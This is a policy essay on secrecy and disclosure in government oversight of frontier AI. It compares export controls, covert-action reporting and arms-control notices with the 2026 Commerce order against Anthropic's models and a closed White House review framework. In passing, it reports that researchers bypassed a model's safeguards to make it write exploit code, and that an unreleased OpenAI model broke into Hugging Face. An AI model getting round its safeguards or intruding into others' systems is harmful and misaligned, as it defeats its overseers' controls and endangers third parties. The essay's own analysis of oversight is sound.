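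The rule's technical limits were public, but only Nvidia's remarks to investors showed how little had resulted from the rule. Securities law requires a listed company to disclose a decision that greatly affects its finances. A privately owned developer would have no such duty, and even a listed one might not consider a conversation with a regulator about a training run important enough to report.

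### Arms sales announced in advance

The United States discloses more about large weapons sales than about most sales of oscilloscopes. The government must notify Congress before formally offering a major weapons sale, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 for NATO members and a few other allies. The Defense Department also posts a public notice naming the buyer, the weapons, the estimated cost and the main contractors, often years before delivery. Officials can put details in a classified annex if publishing them would clearly harm national security.

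The announcements have not prevented a very large trade. Sales through the government's programme came to $117.9 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. Sales totals don't show which buyers went elsewhere, as Saudi Arabia did in 1985 when it bought Tornado jets from Britain after opposition in Congress kept it from buying more American F-15s. Congress's power to object probably mattered more in that case than publicity did.

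Harm to security is harder to measure. An announcement lets the buyer's enemies prepare for the new weapons, but it may also deter them from attacking. The government can waive the waiting period in an emergency, as it did in 2019 for about $8 billion of sales, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress still heard about those sales and voted to block some of them, though Trump vetoed the resolutions.

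Export licensing is good evidence that officials can write a useful public notice while keeping sensitive details in a confidential annex. It is weaker evidence about how competitors would react to a notice, because a rival arms maker can't copy a fighter jet in the time between the notice and the contract, while AI companies can react much faster.

### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Commerce applied an "is informed" letter to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected cyber-defenders.

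At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disclosed the directive to the public the same day.

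The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used section 4817(b)(1) before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

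Lawyers doubted that these powers extended this far. Customers use Anthropic's models over the internet and never receive the weights, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also found it odd that Commerce had used a rule about particular countries to restrict foreigners everywhere. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought there was at least a plausible case that the powers applied, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack.

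Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis when it acted. The public reconstructed what had happened from other sources.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce imposed the licence requirement | Anthropic announced it that day |
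| 15–16 June | The stated reasons and legal basis emerged | Reuters described a copy of the letter; Bloomberg published it |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations for Mythos 5 | Journalists obtained the letter; Anthropic confirmed it |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days | Anthropic announced it |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access, 19 days after switching the models off | Anthropic announced it |
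| July | The bureau's head said other departments had not reviewed the order | Testimony at a House hearing |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, and all eight could write the same demonstration.

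Officials considered the bypass much more serious. David Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable, and an unnamed official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Anthropic's tests are fairly strong evidence that this particular bypass added little danger, but the company had an interest in the result. Outsiders had no comparable account of the government's evidence.

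Members of Congress didn't know much more. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026) published. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, who would decide when to restore access, and whether the department had followed the public-notice process in section 4817. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, testified that "is informed" letters don't need the approval of the other departments that review licences, so the bureau had stopped a product with hundreds of millions of users through a less thorough process than it would use to license Fir's oscilloscope.

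Courts offered no quick remedy either. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the laws people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, still sued on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a court to stop.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the final letter depends on three commitments by Anthropic, including work with the government on standards for future releases. The commitments' specific terms remain undisclosed, and Commerce can reimpose the controls if it thinks Anthropic has broken its commitments. In October, the Congressional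 Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) still said that Commerce had "reportedly" imposed the controls.

### Applying this to training runs

A regulator could publish the threshold and keep the filings confidential, as export licensing does. The bureau handles tens of thousands of applications a year, so notices from at most fifteen companies would add little work. But exporters have a strong reason to file, because they can't legally make a controlled sale without a licence. Tarn could start its training run without a licence, so a duty to give notice would depend on penalties and on officials' ability to spot a missing notice.

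The Anthropic case also shows why companies may fear being frank with a regulator. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved its release. Commerce acted three days after the launch, by private letter and without published criteria. Published criteria for intervention would reduce that fear without making any company's forecasts public.

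Most notices would lead to no decision, so outsiders would lose little by not seeing how officials handled them. But if a regulator secretly ordered a run to stop, the public might never learn of the order, or of a private bargain that ended it. Anthropic's customers noticed within hours that Fable 5 was gone, whereas no customer would lose anything if a regulator halted Tarn's run in April 2027. Tarn might also keep quiet to avoid alarming investors or angering the officials who will read its next notice.

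De Mooy proposes prompt public notice, with a stated basis, whenever a government review restricts a model. The same rule could cover orders to pause training. The regulator would publish the order and a short reason within a few days, and give the full evidence to a congressional committee, including its senior minority member. Tarn's dates, compute and security plan could stay confidential.

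## What classified reporting shows about closed oversight

In closed oversight, a few people outside the reporting body are allowed to learn the facts and can object if something looks wrong. Members of a congressional committee, for example, have to judge some evidence on behalf of a public that can't see it. Regulator-only notice would need this kind of oversight, because outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had acted on Tarn's notice or even read it.

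Governments have used closed oversight for decades, often for secrets much more dangerous than a training schedule. The table compares three systems.

| | US covert action | Chemical Weapons Convention | Hague Code of Conduct on missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The president | 193 member states, which collect data from their chemical companies | More than 140 states |
| Who is told | The intelligence committees of Congress, or eight leaders | The treaty's inspectors and other member states | The other participating states |
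| What they can do | Object in private and try to cut off funding | Inspect, demand explanations and suspend a state's rights | Ask questions |
| What the public sees | Usually nothing | Mainly totals and general reports | Nothing from the notices themselves |

### Covert action

A covert action is an operation abroad in which the United States hides its role, such as secretly paying a political party. The president must approve each one in a written "finding" and normally report it to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only the two party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. These eight people cannot veto the operation.

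Private objections sometimes seem to work. In 2004 Time magazine reported that Nancy Pelosi, one of the eight, had objected strongly to a plan for the CIA to influence Iraq's coming election, and that the administration had scaled it back under pressure from Congress. But the journalist Seymour Hersh reported a year later that the administration had gone ahead through other channels, so outsiders still can't be sure how much her objection achieved.

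Officials can also disclose something in a way that overseers miss. In early 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, used a single sentence of a long briefing to tell the Senate committee about the agency's part in mining Nicaragua's harbours. When members realised in April what the agency had done, the committee's chair, Barry Goldwater, sent Casey a furious letter. Casey apologised and agreed to written rules on what the agency would report, and in October Congress cut off money for the Nicaraguan rebels. Tarn could similarly bury its forecast about cyberattacks in a long filing, which is a good reason to require a short notice with fixed fields.

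Overseers depend on officials to keep them informed. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered CIA director William Casey not to tell Congress. The congressional intelligence committees found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed the American dealings with Iran. Officials had meanwhile used some of the profits to support the Nicaraguan rebels whose funding Congress had stopped.

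Even overseers who receive the facts may be unable to use them. In 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney briefed a similarly small group about a warrantless eavesdropping programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote back that he could not fully evaluate or endorse the programme, because he was not a technician or a lawyer and the secrecy rules stopped him consulting his staff. The public learned of the programme only when The New York Times revealed it in December 2005. A legislator reading Tarn's notice without expert help would be in a similar position.

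### Chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member state to declare any chemical weapons it has, along with civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. American companies send their declarations to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that later proposed quarterly reports on training runs. The information then goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has three levels of classification for it. Other member states can read the declarations but must keep them confidential.

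Inspectors then visit the sites, including about 240 industrial plants in a normal year. A company can cover equipment or restrict access to protect its trade secrets, as long as the inspectors can still check that it isn't making weapons. Member states can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, though none has done so in more than 25 years.

The system has had a major success. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of them by July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile.

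Syria is the best-known failure. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors soon found traces of nerve agents at a site where it had declared none, and they kept asking questions for years. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been linked to the chemical weapons programme, far more than Syria had declared.

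The inspectors had correctly doubted the declaration but couldn't force a government to correct it. An AI regulator would have much more power over a company in its own country. It would still need inspectors with access to Tarn's computing records, because it couldn't tell a false notice from a true one just by reading it.

Spies have also targeted the OPCW. In April 2018, Dutch officials stopped one hacking attempt and expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment beside the organization's headquarters.

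### Missile launch notices

A test launch can look like the start of an attack, so under the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, states notify one another before they launch a ballistic missile or a space rocket. The notice includes the general class of the vehicle, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction, but not the design or payload. Austria runs the secure system for exchanging the notices.

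This is probably the closest of the three systems to prior notice of a training run, since each notice announces a single event and contains only a few facts. Governments often also publicly warn ships and pilots to avoid the area, so there can be both a confidential notice and a vaguer public one for the same launch.

The code is voluntary and has no inspectors. The United States signed it at the start but sent no launch notices for years. Russia complained and suspended its own notices in 2008, and the United States began sending them in 2010. China, Iran and North Korea have not joined. A voluntary exchange among AI companies could break down in the same way.

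Countries can also keep exchanging launch notices when relations are very bad. When Russia suspended its last remaining nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of long-range missile launches under a separate agreement from 1988. Neither country wants the other to mistake a test for an attack.

A notice can fail even when the sender does everything right. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. Even a perfect notice from Tarn would fail in the same way if the regulator never passed it to the agency that protects power stations from hackers.

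### How secrecy accumulates

Patents provide better numbers than covert actions or missile launches, which are too secret or too varied to show whether officials keep information closed for longer than they need to. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order an inventor not to disclose an invention if publication might harm national security. The Patent Office then withholds the patent, and an inventor who discloses the invention anyway can go to prison.

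The Federation of American Scientists has obtained yearly totals of invention secrecy orders through freedom-of-information requests. About 5,100 orders were in force at the end of the 2010 fiscal year and about 5,900 at the end of 2020, a net increase of roughly 80 a year. Some of the increase may be due to more military research. Outsiders can't tell from the totals whether any particular order is justified, because the inventions are secret.

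Each order normally expires after a year unless the government renews it. This may not prevent needless secrecy, because the agency that asked for the order also decides whether the need continues, and renewing is the safer choice for it. An automatic end date for keeping Tarn's training dates secret would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to decide to release them.

Publicity has occasionally led the government to lift a mistaken secrecy order. In 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Davida and his university protested publicly, and officials lifted the order within a few months. Most people under such orders don't have a university to help them, and they can't say publicly what the government has suppressed.

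### An unpublished framework for reviewing models

The United States began a closed system for frontier AI in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would determine which models were above a certain threshold and therefore "covered frontier models".

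Officials also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model would count as covered, and could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get a model early. The government would help choose these partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it classifies the measuring process but not the framework.

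Within days, the government was publishing less about models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and had been publishing some of its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause these reports while the government carried out the order. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results within the government.

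On 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but pointed out that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid models with security flaws.

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted the official as saying that the fact that things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a briefing on 4 August. These reports could both be true if officials had kept the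 final version from the companies until then.

At that briefing, officials presented the framework but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Nvidia also attended and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from attendees or people who spoke to them.

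According to these accounts, the framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and the government would keep it in a secure environment and log all access. The company's staff might have only limited access during the review. There was no process for companies to report publicly on incidents a model causes before release, even though OpenAI's unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

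### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) names the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security as defendants. The group asked for the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and legal authority, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

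The science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them redacted. They showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a status report filed on 15 September and reached an agreement with the government that month. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages on behalf of all four defendants. The government had to list the records and its reasons for withholding them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*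 (2026) summarises the list.

| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

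The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified, because this exemption covers only properly classified information. The government may have classified the framework later. Agencies can do this even after someone requests a document, but only if a senior official is personally involved. In that case, the companies would have seen the framework before it was classified.

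The other grounds seem weaker for the framework than for the messages. The 2015 law mainly protects information that companies share about cyber threats, but officials wrote the framework themselves. The exemption for internal advice is meant to protect frank discussion before a decision, but the framework was finished and officials had shown it to outsiders. The government could still argue that the president's communications have stronger protection.

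Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments when it reported the refusal on 6 November, and no ruling or release of the framework has come to light since.

### Reasons for keeping it closed

The administration gave little explanation at first, and the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). In the October letter, the government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the trusted partners' names came from confidential customer lists. The second argument is fairly convincing for a full list of names, which would show attackers who has access to a powerful model and competitors who is buying it, but it does not justify withholding the criteria for choosing partners.

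Cairncross explained the administration's preference for a flexible arrangement over formal rules by telling a conference on 4 August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was approved, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). But this argument is about how often officials should revise the framework, and they could publish a seven-page document and replace it every week if necessary.

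Semafor columnist Reed Albergotti offered a more sympathetic explanation. Albergotti conceded that secret tests for medicines or cars would not inspire confidence, but thought the government had little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. On this view, AI resembles aviation in the 1920s, before decades of accidents and research made flying safe. The framework is really useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber abilities, Albergotti argued, and any country would want to keep that private.

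This is a good argument for keeping tests secret, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them. It is a weaker argument for keeping the framework secret, because if the document contains little, publishing it would do little harm. Early aviation also gives the critics some support. A 1926 American law required the Commerce Department to investigate civil air accidents and publish their causes, which let others learn from each crash. The new framework reportedly has no process for public incident reports.

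### The objections

Protect Democracy argues that secret rules prevent anyone from holding the government to account, because Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and courts can't review decisions they don't know about. The group also worries that officials could give certain companies or countries early access as a favour. It doesn't claim to have evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find any while the criteria are secret.

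Eight members of Congress are normally told about even the most sensitive covert operations. Officials showed the AI framework to Meta and Nvidia, but Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen it.

Companies outside the briefing have a more practical complaint, which is that they don't know how to plan for a review. Suppose Elm, the smaller fictional developer, finishes a strong cyber model in 2027. Tarn attended the briefing and can plan its launch around a 30-day review. Elm doesn't know what counts as state of the art, whether officials would want its model or how its customers could become trusted partners. It might delay its launch for a review it didn't need, or skip the review and lose customers to Tarn, which could advertise that the government had examined its model.

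*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. On 9 September, 28 groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), repeats the complaint about small developers. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages, but wanted the standards and basic procedure made public.

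The disadvantage may be smaller than critics fear. Developers that release their weights apparently fall outside the framework and so avoid the delay, which some observers think could help them catch up. Nobody outside government has measured the effect on sales. But the complaint is also about unequal knowledge, which publication would fix with almost no loss of security.

Other critics focus on the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. A civilian agency would publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would keep the tests secret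 while adding a second group of people able to understand them, which Rockefeller lacked in 2003.

De Mooy also wants the review to have a firm deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was available only to a restricted group of users for about two weeks in the summer, but nobody had defined when the government's review period began or what would justify extending it. De Mooy would let the developer release its model after the deadline unless officials cited a specific legal power to stop it. The government would also publish, each year, how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

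### Release reviews and notice of training

The framework concerns the release of models and does not require notice before training starts. Suppose Tarn took part and planned to give its model to trusted partners on 30 September 2027. The 30-day review would begin on 31 August, the day Tarn finishes training and six months after the run began. Tarn could ask officials earlier whether the model would be covered, since the order mentions models "under development", but it would not have to.

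The framework is therefore an imperfect test of regulator-only notice. Hadfield, Kolt, McKernon and their colleagues described openly what companies would file, and their proposals don't require secret rules. Their registries would also rest on legislation, whereas the framework is voluntary and the government has not publicly identified a law that authorises it. Supporters of confidential filing can fairly object to the framework too.

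The dispute shows how a promise of confidentiality to companies can protect the government. Officials approved the trusted partners, but they justify hiding their choices partly by citing the companies' customer lists. Similarly, a regulator could read Tarn's security plan, tell the company that Level 3 was good enough, and later refuse to release that decision because it described the plan. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the regulator to publish its approvals, with a short reason, as well as its orders to pause a run.

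A law on training runs would also have to name its overseers. Executive Order 14409 gives no one in Congress a right to see the framework or the results of reviews. The law could give the notices to particular members of both parties and let them consult cleared technical staff. The president could still withhold the notices, as Reagan withheld notice of the arms sales, but would be breaking a clear rule.

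According to the Journal, officials stopped CAISI's reports with an instruction. A later administration could stop publication of yearly totals of training notices just as easily if the law did not require it. De Mooy proposes requiring a reviewing body that misses a mandatory report to notify an inspector general or Congress. If it kept missing reports, its authority would lapse until Congress renewed it.
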